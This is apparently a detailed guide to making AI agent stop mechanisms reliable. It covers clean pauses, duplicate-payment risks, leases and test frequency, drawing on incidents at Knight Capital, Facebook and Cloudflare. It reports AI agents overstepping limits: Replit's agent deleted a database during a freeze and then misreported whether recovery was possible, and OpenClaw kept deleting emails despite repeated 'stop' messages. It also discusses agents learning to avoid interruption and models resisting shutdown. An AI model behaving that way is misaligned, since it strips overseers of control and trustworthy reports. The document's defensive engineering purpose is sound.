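| Lock | The program marked an order as in use, so staff can't edit it | Release it once no program is working on the order |
| Half-updated record | An order is marked as refunded but the accounts still show a sale | Complete the update or reverse it |
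| Scheduled task | A reminder email will go out in three days | Cancel it or give the case to a clerk |
| Sent message | A customer has an email that promises €60 | Keep the promise or send a correction |

The locks an interrupted agent leaves behind are easy to overlook. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents at set points in their work and recorded whether they recovered. One agent left a lock file in Git, a program that tracks versions of software, and Git then rejected the next attempt.

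Skipped steps are even harder to notice because they leave no trace. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refund agent whose email tool fails just after the payment. An agent built with one popular framework issued the refund but dropped the email without reporting the failure, so the customer received money without an explanation. Stopping the agent between the payment and the email would have the same result.

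### The order of a clean pause

If the shop has a few minutes to spare, it can pause the agent in five steps:

1. Refuse new work. New claims go to staff, and the shop turns off the timers that start scheduled tasks.
2. Reach a safe point. Each conversation completes the action it has begun and starts no others, except that one which has just submitted a refund also updates the order record.
3. Save the state of every conversation, including the results so far and any requests still waiting.
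4. Withdraw access by revoking the agent's credentials.
5. Reconcile with outside systems. A clerk compares the payment service's list of refunds with the order records and investigates every mismatch.

Changing the sequence of these steps causes problems. If the shop revokes the credentials before the safe point, the program may be unable to update an order it has just refunded. If the shop saves the state too early, the saved copy lacks the program's last few actions.

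In an emergency, the shop should still withdraw access first and accept that the clerk will have more to reconcile. The withdrawal can take effect in the middle of a task. *Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026), a developer's paper about its own platform, reports six tests in which the developer withdrew an agent's permission after the agent had read some data. In all six, the platform blocked the write that would have followed.

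### One interrupted payment

Suppose someone presses the kill switch after the bank has accepted the €60 refund for the lost lamp, but before the agent program has recorded the result.

Engineers have three established methods for dealing with this situation: checkpoints, idempotency keys and compensating actions. Each solves a different part of the problem.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state that the program can resume from. Here, the program saved its last checkpoint just before it submitted the refund. When it restarts, it loads a conversation in which the model has requested a refund and no result has come back, so it submits the refund again and the customer receives €120.

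A journal reduces this risk. The program records each action in the journal before starting it and again when it finishes. If the journal shows a start but no finish, the outcome is uncertain, and the program can wait for someone to check with the payment service. Nexilume's platform works this way. When Nexilume killed the process running a task, the journal cut duplicate entries from six per task to none. It added about 0.9 seconds to a normal run.

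Many developers rely on a framework, a ready-made kit for building agents, to handle checkpoints. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks and found that resuming does not mean the same thing in all of them. CrewAI's documentation said it would resume without repeating completed work, but the software repeated it. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that some steps will run again.

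LangGraph repeated completed work after Khan killed the process, even though it had saved a record of that work, but it did not do so after a planned pause. An operator who has tested only the pause button could therefore get duplicate payments the first time they use the kill switch.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Payments are not naturally idempotent, but a payment service can make them so by accepting a unique key with each request. The interrupted refund would then go as follows:

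1. The agent program creates a key for this refund and saves it.
2. It submits the refund with the key.
3. The payment service pays €60 and stores the key with the result.
4. The kill switch ends the program.
5. After the restart, the program submits the refund again with the same key.
6. The payment service recognises the key, pays nothing, and returns the stored result.
7. The program updates the order record.

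Sah and colleagues tested almost exactly this situation in their main experiment, where an outside service completed a change but the confirmation never reached the agent. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the change in 53 per cent of runs with two small open models, and in 58 per cent with two commercial ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

Adding keys to every request helped only a little, because just three of the twelve simulated services checked them. With the small models, duplicates fell from 53 to 45 per cent. When Sah and colleagues made all twelve services check keys, the commercial models produced no duplicates. They also recovered in 97 per cent of the runs they could complete without a fault. An operator should therefore confirm that a service honours keys and find out how long it stores them.

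If a service doesn't accept keys, then before trying again the program can check whether the change already happened. On four of the tasks, this raised the recovery rate from 43 to 75 per cent.

Neither method worked well when a change stopped halfway, such as a database update that had created some tables and not others. Retrying with keys recovered none of these runs, and checking first recovered 26 per cent, all on a single task where the agent could see what was missing and complete it.

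Who creates the key also matters. In a small pilot with 17 interrupted tasks, Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, let a model create the keys for its own operations. The keys did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key when it tried again. A service that receives a repeated payment request with a new key would treat it as a new payment.

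Trofimov and Novikov also considered making the key from the content of the request. This would have caught most duplicates, but it would also have treated many necessary repeat requests as duplicates. If a customer's order includes two €60 lamps and the courier loses both, two identical refunds are correct. The shop could avoid both problems by having its ordinary software number each claim and use that number as the key.

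### Compensating actions

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed a way for databases to handle completed work that turns out to be unwanted. They split a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, and the database guarantees that either all of them succeed or compensating transactions amend what has been done. An AI agent booking a trip could similarly cancel a flight it had booked if it then couldn't find a hotel.

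To resolve the interrupted refund, the shop first has to find out whether the claim was genuine. If it was, a clerk only needs to complete the record. If the parcel did arrive, the shop compensates by cancelling the refund before the bank pays it out, or by asking the customer for the money back. The customer may refuse, so compensation can fail in a way that restoring a file usually doesn't.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) present software that logs every tool call an agent makes. If a call fails and neither a retry nor an alternative tool works, the software runs a compensating action to undo each completed call, starting with the latest.

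In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three attempts, the rival system SagaLLM in one, and an ordinary LangGraph agent in none. When Perera and colleagues switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to the more capable GPT-5.4, all the systems failed every time. Three attempts per system are too few to rank them, but the failures show that undoing completed actions is not yet routine.

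RAC also has a risky default. If it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. An email tool has no such action, so during rollback RAC would skip the email that promises a customer €60.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Undoing changes to an agent's own files is easy and fast. In *Cordon* (2026), a system for reversing an agent's work, the median rollback took about four milliseconds. Actions that reach other people or companies are much harder to reverse. *NaSh* (2025) points out that some services allow an undo only within a time limit, and that others may reverse an action without refunding the charge.

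Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 agent tools by how far their effects can be reversed. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they placed 115 in the most severe class. This class includes anything that discloses information to outsiders, because people who have read a public message still know what it said after it is deleted. The ratings are drafts and probably somewhat optimistic, because when Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, he moved 67 to a more severe class and only 6 to a milder one.

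Waghmare and Sufi showed that restoring even a perfect backup of a file erases any edits a colleague has made since. Merging the old and current versions preserved those edits when they were in a separate paragraph, but a person had to resolve any that overlapped.

It is often better to delay an action that nobody can undo. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back an agent's emails until the rest of the task has succeeded, and discards them if someone stops the agent before then. In the paper's tests, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

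Atomix had less of an advantage in general recovery. With faults in 30 per cent of tool calls, it completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly, while a simpler method based on checkpoints completed 16. The other methods completed two at most. The refund shop could get the main benefit by sending its confirmation email at the end of each case, after the program has updated the order record.

### Letting the agent repair its own mistakes

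Trofimov and Novikov's main study suggests that it is unwise to let a restarted agent clean up after itself unsupervised. They examined recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after making some of its changes and the agent then carried on. They estimate that about 25 per cent of these recoveries did further harm, such as ordering a product twice or emptying a shopping cart that the user had filled. The agent did not repair the damage before the run ended in any of the 30 harmful cases behind that estimate.

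The failures were programming errors, not deliberate stops, and most of the runs used models from before 2026, but newer models also struggle. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) gave 12 models saved tasks that already contained one mistake. The best model fully recovered in 16 per cent of cases without help, and in 27 per cent when given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it.

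Those figures include some mistakes that nobody could have fixed. With repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol recovered fully in 13 of 18 customer-service cases that had a known fix. An agent might therefore be useful for carrying out repairs that a person has already worked out. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that agents that can undo a failed repair and try again solved at least 1.5 times as many cloud-computing problems as earlier agents.

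The operator should not treat a completed task as proof that the original mistake has been fixed. In one part of Dokme and colleagues' study, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the mistake in place, and in some of them a duplicate payment remained. The refund shop should have a clerk or ordinary software compare the shop's records with the payment service's.

Agent developers have paid little attention to pausing and restarting agents without leaving damage behind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

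### When draining is wrong

Before draining a faulty agent (letting it finish its current work before it stops), the operator has to weigh the harm it will do in that time against the effort of repairing the work that an immediate stop would interrupt.

Suppose sorting out an interrupted conversation costs the shop €5 of a clerk's time, so breaking off all forty open conversations would cost €200. If the shop expects four or more of them to end in a wrongful €60 refund, it should stop them all at once. If the agent is only misspelling customers' names, the shop should let the conversations finish.

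If an agent is halfway through moving a customer database, an abrupt stop could leave two partial copies, so draining would usually be right unless the agent is corrupting the records as it moves them. Draining would almost never be right for an agent that is deleting data with no backup or publishing private information, because the operator can't reverse the harm.

Every drain needs a deadline, because a faulty agent may never finish. The agents that ran up a $47,000 bill were stuck in a loop, and *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) adds that every health check passed throughout. The story comes from another blog and is hard to confirm, but a drain would not stop a loop like that.

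### Keeping the service running

Customers will still have claims while the agent is off. The shop can handle them with staff, a simpler system or a second model provider, but each has limits.

Staff can handle unusual cases, but there may not be enough staff to cover the agent's work. If the agent normally settles 300 claims a day and a clerk needs ten minutes for each, the shop would need about seven clerks to do the 50 hours of work a day. Some operators have nobody to take over. NEDA, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tessa two days before its human helpline was due to close.

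A simpler system could be a web form that records the claim, with a reply promised within two days. The form keeps claims from getting lost and lets the clerks start with the urgent ones, though it doesn't settle any.

A second provider helps if the first has an outage or withdraws its model, but not if the shop's own instructions are at fault, because the program would send them to the new model too. The shop also has to make sure the old agent doesn't keep running alongside the new one. In a test in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), a replacement process resumed a task from a checkpoint, using a new one-time code, and the system rejected a late reply that carried the old code. The test did not include an interrupted payment.

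Some writers argue that a kill switch is the wrong tool for an agent that a business depends on. NHIMG's *What breaks when organisations use a kill switch for AI agent governance?* warns that using one can cause a new incident, with dropped tasks, missing logs and customers left waiting. The manual fallback may be less secure than the agent. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that shutdowns could disrupt organisations' daily work and urges them to have a plan.

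NHIMG's alternative is staged containment. The operator first slows the agent down or cuts off its most sensitive tools, then limits it to reading data and saves its state in case it has to be stopped completely. NHIMG offers this as industry guidance and has not tested it, but it fits the chatbot cases in which restricting one function was enough.

Staged containment takes time and, like any restriction, requires the operator to know roughly where the fault is. An operator without that time or knowledge needs to be able to stop everything. The more a business depends on an agent, the more it needs both a kill switch and a tested fallback.

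The shop could run a simple rehearsal by switching the agent off for an hour on a quiet morning and sending every claim to staff. Any disruption would be worse in an unplanned shutdown. The shop would learn how many claims the clerks can handle, whether they can find the half-finished cases, and whether their logins still work after the agent's credentials stop working.

### Return to service

Before the shop switches its agent back on, it should meet five conditions.

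Before restarting an agent, the operator should have copies of the logs, instructions and saved conversations from the time of the fault. The restarted agent may overwrite the originals, and without these records nobody can work out which customers the fault affected.

Before restarting the agent, the shop should understand the cause of the failure well enough to act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agents' state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. The shop should be able to name what it has changed and show that the agent now handles the saved bad cases correctly, but it doesn't need a complete explanation of the failure.

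A restart should include a check of the agent's old queues and memory. Refunds queued before the stop may still be waiting, and an agent with long-term memory may have stored a false rule, such as "parcels marked delivered are usually lost". *ElephantAgent* (2026) describes returning an agent's memory to a checkpoint that an auditor has approved. This also discards any legitimate updates made since the checkpoint, which the user then has to add again.

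The shop should limit the agent's first use after a restart, perhaps to a small share of claims, with a clerk confirming each refund. The trial has to be long enough to reveal the fault. If the agent still gets one refund in twenty wrong, a trial of 20 refunds has a 36 per cent chance of including no errors. With 60 refunds, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

Finally, a named person should approve the restart. This makes someone responsible for checking the other four conditions and guards against an accidental restart, like Tay's during testing.

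The software should also ensure that one approval restarts the work only once. Khan had several processes resume the same paused task at the same time. In 36 of 40 test settings, the action awaiting approval ran once for every process, so two servers that both picked up a clerk's approval could each send the refund. Khan fixed this with a check in the shared database that lets only one process continue.

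## What makes a stop mechanism reliable?

A stop mechanism is reliable if it works when someone needs it, which may be months or years after anyone last used it. An operator can improve the odds by meeting six requirements, each of which prevents a different failure:

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | In the refund shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence from the agent | The agent carries on because the stop depends on its cooperation | A gateway refuses refunds, whatever the model writes |
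| No shared dependency | The fault that makes a stop necessary also disables the stop | Staff can reach the control when the shop's own network is down |
| A safe default when contact is lost | A cut-off agent keeps working and nobody can reach it | Refunds cease if the agent loses touch with the shop |
| Coverage of every copy | One forgotten copy keeps running | The shop has a current list of agents and sub-agents |
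| Confirmation that action has ceased | Staff believe the agent has stopped, but it hasn't | A clerk checks the payment service for new refunds |
| Regular live tests | The control broke months ago and nobody noticed | Staff stop the real agent once a month |

Some of the most detailed accounts of stops that failed or misfired come from a stockbroker, a social network and two internet infrastructure companies. Those incidents did not involve AI agents, but they are useful evidence because the controls that stop an agent are ordinary software too.

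### An instruction to stop is not a stop

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway. By SaaStr's count, the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

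Lemkin's freeze consisted entirely of text. SaaStr says he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. These became part of the model's input and could make it less likely to output a deletion command. But the agent program still had direct access to the live database, so when the model did output one, the program carried it out. According to SaaStr, Replit's design at the time made it impossible to enforce a true freeze.

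A freeze would have held if it had removed the agent's permission to write to the database, whatever the model then requested.

The agent's statements afterwards were also unreliable. It told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he recovered it. It also wrote that it had panicked, which is weak evidence of the cause because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Operators should check what an agent has done, and whether it has stopped, in records that the agent doesn't write.

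Replit has since replaced the instruction with access controls. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database can still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but only after the user approves them.

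Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, as Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* notes. A stop mechanism that works without the model's cooperation protects against both such resistance and simple failures to follow instructions.

### Agents that learn from being interrupted

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, the "red button" research by Orseau and Armstrong that made headlines in 2016, examines how repeated stops affect an agent that is still learning. It covers reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

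"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay inside. Its designers didn't want that, but the robot learns from the interruptions as if they were part of its task.

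A smaller example in the paper shows the effect in numbers. An agent can earn 1 point per step on a route where people sometimes interrupt it, or 0.9 points per step on a route where they never do. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the first route is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or 2 points, and the second is worth 1.8. If the agent loses its point to an interruption at least half the time, the first route is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account will therefore choose the second route and avoid them.

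Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Their method treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, separate from the task. At each step:

Chance of an action = θI × (its chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)

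Here I is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption and 0 if it doesn't, though it can also take values in between. The interruption policy might be "stand still". The number θ is the chance that the interruption takes effect once someone presses the button.

Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next. If someone shuts down a robot that has gone outside to carry a box, Q-learning still values going outside as if the robot could have carried the box. A similar method called Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually took next, so the shutdown lowers the value of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible under certain conditions, and show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible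 too.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite environment in which the agent can reach any situation from any other and keeps trying every action. Constant interruptions could prevent it from trying some actions, so θ, the probability that the button works, has to start below 1 and approach 1 over time. The button must therefore sometimes fail early in training. That may be acceptable for a robot in a laboratory, but an operator would want a second control that always works, such as cutting the power.

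The result has limited bearing on the refund agent because its model normally doesn't learn while running. A similar bias could arise if the provider later trained a model on records of interrupted runs and rewarded it for finishing the task. A stop button could still be broken even if the agent has no tendency to avoid it.

### When the stop fails along with the system

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a maintenance command to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook (2021) explained that it had a tool to block such mistakes, but a bug kept the tool from stopping the command.

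The engineers then could not connect to the data centres to repair the damage. Their normal route ran over the network that had just gone down, and a separate emergency route was down as well. Many of their diagnostic tools depended on Facebook's domain name servers, which computers use to find one another by name, and those were unreachable too.

Facebook sent people to the data centres, but it had designed the buildings to be hard to enter and the equipment to be hard to modify. The NZ Herald reported that some staff at Facebook's offices couldn't open doors because their digital badges had stopped working.

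Facebook's engineers were locked out while trying to restore a system, but the same lockout would have kept them from halting a faulty program inside a data centre. Facebook judged that its strict security was worth a slower recovery. An operator of AI agents may not want to accept that tradeoff for a stop control, since an agent might do harm for as long as its operator is locked out.

Customers can share a dependency with their supplier in the same way. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025. Its control panel mostly worked, but most customers could not log in because the login page used another Cloudflare product that was down (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

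Cloudflare also sells Access, a service that controls who can reach a company's internal applications. During the outage, existing sessions continued, new logins failed, and changes to Access settings either failed or spread very slowly. A company that tried to revoke someone's access then might have found that the change did not go through and the person stayed connected.

The refund shop can look for such problems by listing everything its staff would need to stop the agent, which might include a login, a phone, an internet connection and the payment service's phone number. If the login page runs on the same cloud service as the agent, the shop needs another way to stop the agent. A printed emergency number for the payment service would be an inexpensive option.

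### Leases

A stop command can't reach an agent that has lost contact with its operator. An operator can prepare for this by giving the agent a lease, which is a permission that runs out unless someone keeps renewing it. For the refund agent, it could work like this:

1. A renewal service gives the agent permission to submit refunds for two minutes.
2. The agent program asks for a new lease every minute.
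3. The service renews the lease unless the shop has told it to stop.
4. The gateway checks the lease before forwarding each refund, and refuses if the lease has expired.

To stop the agent, the shop tells the service not to renew the agent's lease, which is its temporary permission to issue refunds. If the connection breaks, the lease expires and refunds stop without anyone doing anything. The gateway has to enforce the lease by its own clock, because a check inside a faulty agent program might fail with the rest of the program. Short-lived tokens are one way to build a lease.

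The length of the lease limits the damage an agent can do after the shop refuses to renew it. If the agent is paying out one wrongful €60 refund a minute, the shop can lose at most €120 more with a two-minute lease and €3,600 more with a one-hour lease.

Shorter leases make the agent more dependent on the renewal service. A Google Cloud outage in June 2025 shows what can happen when a service that grants permissions fails. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to Service Control, which checks whether each request is authorised and within its limits. Service Control crashed around the world, and requests to many Google products failed. Recovery began within 40 minutes, but took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one of the largest regions.

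If the shop's renewal service went down for 40 minutes, a two-minute lease would leave the agent unable to pay refunds for at least 38 of them. At 300 claims a day, spread evenly, about eight customers would have to wait. That is a minor problem for a refund agent, but a similar interruption might be unacceptable for an agent that schedules ambulances. With a one-hour lease renewed every minute, the agent would keep working through the whole outage.

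After the outage, Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that requests would go through if a check failed. Cloudflare made a similar promise for many of its systems. This makes sense for a check on usage limits, where blocking every customer does more harm than letting a few exceed their limits. A lease on refunds should do the opposite and fail closed. The shop could also set the failure behavior separately for each tool, so that the agent can still look up parcels when it can't pay refunds.

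An expired lease can leave work half done, so the gateway should refuse new refunds but still let the program update the order record for a refund the payment service has already accepted.

A default that is safe for one machine can also be harmful when every machine applies it at once. Facebook's domain name servers withdrew their addresses from the internet whenever they lost contact with its data centres. This was sensible if one server had a bad connection, because users could go to another. In October 2021 all the servers lost contact and withdrew their addresses, so nobody could find them even though they were still running. Likewise, a single failed renewal service could halt every agent a company runs, so a large operator might want separate services for separate groups of agents.

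Restarting everything at once causes trouble too. When Google's systems came back, the restarting programs overloaded a database they all relied on. Google planned to prevent this by having each program wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure. Agents that renew leases should do the same.

### Every copy, and proof that it has stopped

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital began sending millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The firm took 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

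Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The trouble started in late July, when a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one, and no second person checked the work. The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had not used since 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on.

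The old function had its own stop mechanism, a counter that ended the buying or selling once an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and had never tested the function again. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

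Knight had no procedure for halting the router. Its unmatched trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any control that could block orders. Senior staff saw the account grow when the market opened. The monitoring screen they used did not show the limits, sent no alerts and became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

The technology team then searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. This rollback made things worse because those servers still had the old function, which now began to run there as well.

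Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. If the loss built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have kept it to about $50 million, even if nobody yet understood the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Knight missed a server while installing software, and an operator can just as easily miss one while stopping an agent, especially if the agent has sub-agents. The operator should use software to keep an up-to-date list of running copies, since nobody will have time to compile one during an emergency.

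The operator then has to confirm that the harmful action has stopped, and the best place to check is where the action takes effect. The SEC criticised Knight, among other failings, for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The refund shop could compare the payments the payment service accepts with the claims customers have made.

Seeing no new refunds after the stop is only weak evidence that it worked, because customers may not have written in or the monitoring may have failed. During Google's outage, some customers got no warning because their monitoring also ran on Google Cloud, and Google itself could not post a notice for about an hour. The shop can get stronger evidence by using the agent's credential to submit a one-cent refund to an account the shop owns. If the payment service refuses the refund, the credential no longer works. The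 shop should repeat this test for every credential and every route to the payment service.

### Google's red button and Cloudflare's kill switch

When Google added new checks to Service Control on 29 May 2025, it included a stop control, a "red button" that could turn them off. Two weeks later, somebody entered a policy with blank fields, which made the checks crash the program. The policy reached every region within seconds, and the crashes caused an outage.

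| Time from the start | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers began to investigate |
| Within 10 minutes | They had found the cause and started to prepare the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout was complete and services began to recover |

The button worked, but it took far longer to spread around the world than the fault had. About 30 minutes passed between finding the cause and finishing the button's rollout. Preparation took half of that time, and Google's report doesn't explain why. An operator who wants a stop to take seconds has to prepare it in advance and measure how long it takes to reach every server.

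A kill switch can itself cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare engineers used one to turn off an internal testing tool, and the order reached the company's whole network within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reported that for about 25 minutes afterwards, websites accounting for about 28 per cent of the web traffic it handles returned errors.

Cloudflare's kill switch turned off individual rules in the software that filters web traffic. Its engineers had used the switch several times before and followed the standard procedure this time, but they had never used it on a rule that ran another set of rules. The switch skipped that rule correctly. Because of a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, a later piece of code then looked for the results of the skipped rules and crashed when it found none.

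Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes Cloudflare as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". That system was a kill switch, which Cloudflare used 17 days after an earlier outage in November. After the November outage, the company had listed more global kill switches among its planned improvements. The same system had helped to end earlier incidents, so its failure in December doesn't make the plan a bad one, but each new switch adds software that can fail.

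The refund agent could have a similar bug. Suppose the shop switches off the refund tool, but the next part of the program expects a reference number from the payment service. If the program crashes without one, customers who only wanted to track a parcel lose the agent as well.

Both companies planned to roll out changes more gradually, so that a bad one would do less damage before somebody noticed. An emergency stop can't be very gradual. A reasonable compromise might be to apply it to a few conversations first, check for a few seconds that nothing else breaks, and then apply it everywhere. If the agent is losing €60 a minute, a 30-second trial costs about €30. Where the harm is severe, the operator should skip the trial and accept the risk of an outage.

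### How often to test

Knight's counter stopped working in 2005, and nobody found out until 2012. Safety engineers have a simple formula for protections that can fail silently like this. It gives the average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the protection will not work when someone needs it:

Average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

Suppose a protection fails silently at rate λ and is tested at intervals of T. The chance that it has failed is zero right after a successful test and rises to about λT just before the next one, so it averages about λT/2. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, takes this formula from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems.

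Suppose the shop's kill switch fails silently once every two years on average, so λ is 0.5 per year. This number is purely illustrative, as are the others in this calculation. With monthly tests, the average chance of failure is 0.5 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 2 per cent. With yearly tests, the formula gives 25 per cent. It overestimates when λT is large, because it doesn't allow for the fact that a switch that has already failed can't fail again. The exact formula is:

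1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

For yearly tests this gives about a 21 per cent chance that the switch will fail, so it is poor protection. The shop can reduce that chance to 2 per cent just by testing the switch every month.

### A second way to stop

The shop could also add a second, separate stop. If the first is a rule at the gateway, the second might be an arrangement with the payment service to suspend refunds. With monthly tests, both would be out of action about 0.06 per cent of the time if they failed independently.

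In practice, some causes disable both. The same person may hold both passwords, or both controls may depend on the same internet connection. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, cover such common-cause failures in a set of university slides on the formula. Suppose that 10 per cent of silent failures have a shared cause. The calculation then has two parts:

- **Shared causes:** these occur at a rate of 0.05 per year, so the chance is 0.05 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 0.21 per cent.
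- **Separate causes:** each stop fails on its own at a rate of 0.45 per year. The chance that both have failed is (0.45 × 1/12)² ÷ 3, or about 0.05 per cent.

The division by 3 comes from averaging over the month, given that the shop tests both stops on the same day. The total is about 0.26 per cent, and shared causes account for four-fifths of it.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Average chance that no stop works |
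| --- | --- |
| One stop, tested yearly | 21% |
| One stop, tested monthly | 2% |
| Two stops, tested monthly, 10% shared causes | 0.26% |
| Three stops, tested monthly, 10% shared causes | 0.21% |
| Two stops, tested monthly, 5% shared causes | 0.16% |

Adding a third stop improves reliability less than halving the causes of failure that the existing stops share. At Facebook, the normal and emergency routes failed in the same incident, and another route over the same backbone would not have helped. The shop would do better to give the two passwords to different people and make sure one of the stops works by telephone.

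### What the test has to include

HSE limits the formula to protections that are needed no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as they are tested. The formula also assumes that repairs take little time compared with the interval between tests. An operator who stops an agent every week is outside these limits, but will learn from normal use whether the control works.

The measure also fits hardware better than software, and *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* describes it as primarily oriented towards hardware. A program doesn't wear out between tests the way a rusting valve can. A software stop usually breaks because somebody changes something around it, such as by replacing a password, adding an agent or moving a service to a new address. The shop should therefore test its stop after every such change as well as once a month.

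Some software faults are there from the start but appear only in particular circumstances. Cloudflare could have tested its kill switch on ordinary rules every day and never found the bug. A useful set of tests has to cover each kind of stop the operator might use, such as blocking one tool, ending one conversation or halting every agent, at different points in a task.

Frequent testing can lose much of its benefit if the tests skip part of the stop mechanism. Suppose the shop tests the switch each month but checks whether the payment service refuses the agent's refunds only in a full test once a year. If the monthly test reveals 80 per cent of silent failures and the other 20 per cent are found only in the full test, the average chance of failure rises from about 2 per cent to about 6 per cent, using the same illustrative failure rate.

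Testing the live system also carries risks. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, then mistakenly kept using the test data when trading began on Monday, which cost it nearly $7.5 million. The refund shop should run its test at a quiet time, use a test customer and its own bank account, and check afterwards that it has restored every setting.

Facebook had long practised for major failures with "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It credited the drills with helping it restore services without further crashes after its 2021 outage. But it had never practised losing the entire backbone, and its engineers only learned during the outage that they could not get in.

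## Who should be able to stop an agent, and on what evidence?

Even a working stop control is useful only if someone can reach it, has permission to use it, and will use it on incomplete evidence. An operator's best policy is to let many people pause an agent but only a few restart it, and to decide in advance how much suspicion justifies a pause.

### Access at three in the morning

The refund agent works all night, so the shop needs someone on call who carries a phone, answers alerts within an agreed time and can act from home. A second person takes over if the first doesn't answer. If each independently responds within five minutes on nine nights out of ten, the shop will reach at least one of them on 99 nights out of 100.

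Okta's manual procedure requires an administrator, who can also alter the agent or issue it new credentials. The shop may not want to give everyone on the rota that much power. A narrower permission would let the holder only pause the agent and revoke its payment credential. The control should work from an ordinary phone, and the shop should test this by starting some of its live tests with a call at night.

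In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, found she couldn't stop an agent from her phone. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, open-source software that runs a personal agent on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), her inbox was so large that the program had to shorten the conversation to fit the model's limits (called compaction), and the shortened version left out her instruction to wait for approval.

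The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed every process on it, according to messages quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states more cautiously that the agent attempted to delete the emails.

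Yue could message the agent from her phone but could not control the program. She might have been able to revoke its access in her email account's settings, which usually works from a phone, but few people would think of that while their emails were disappearing.

### Break-glass access

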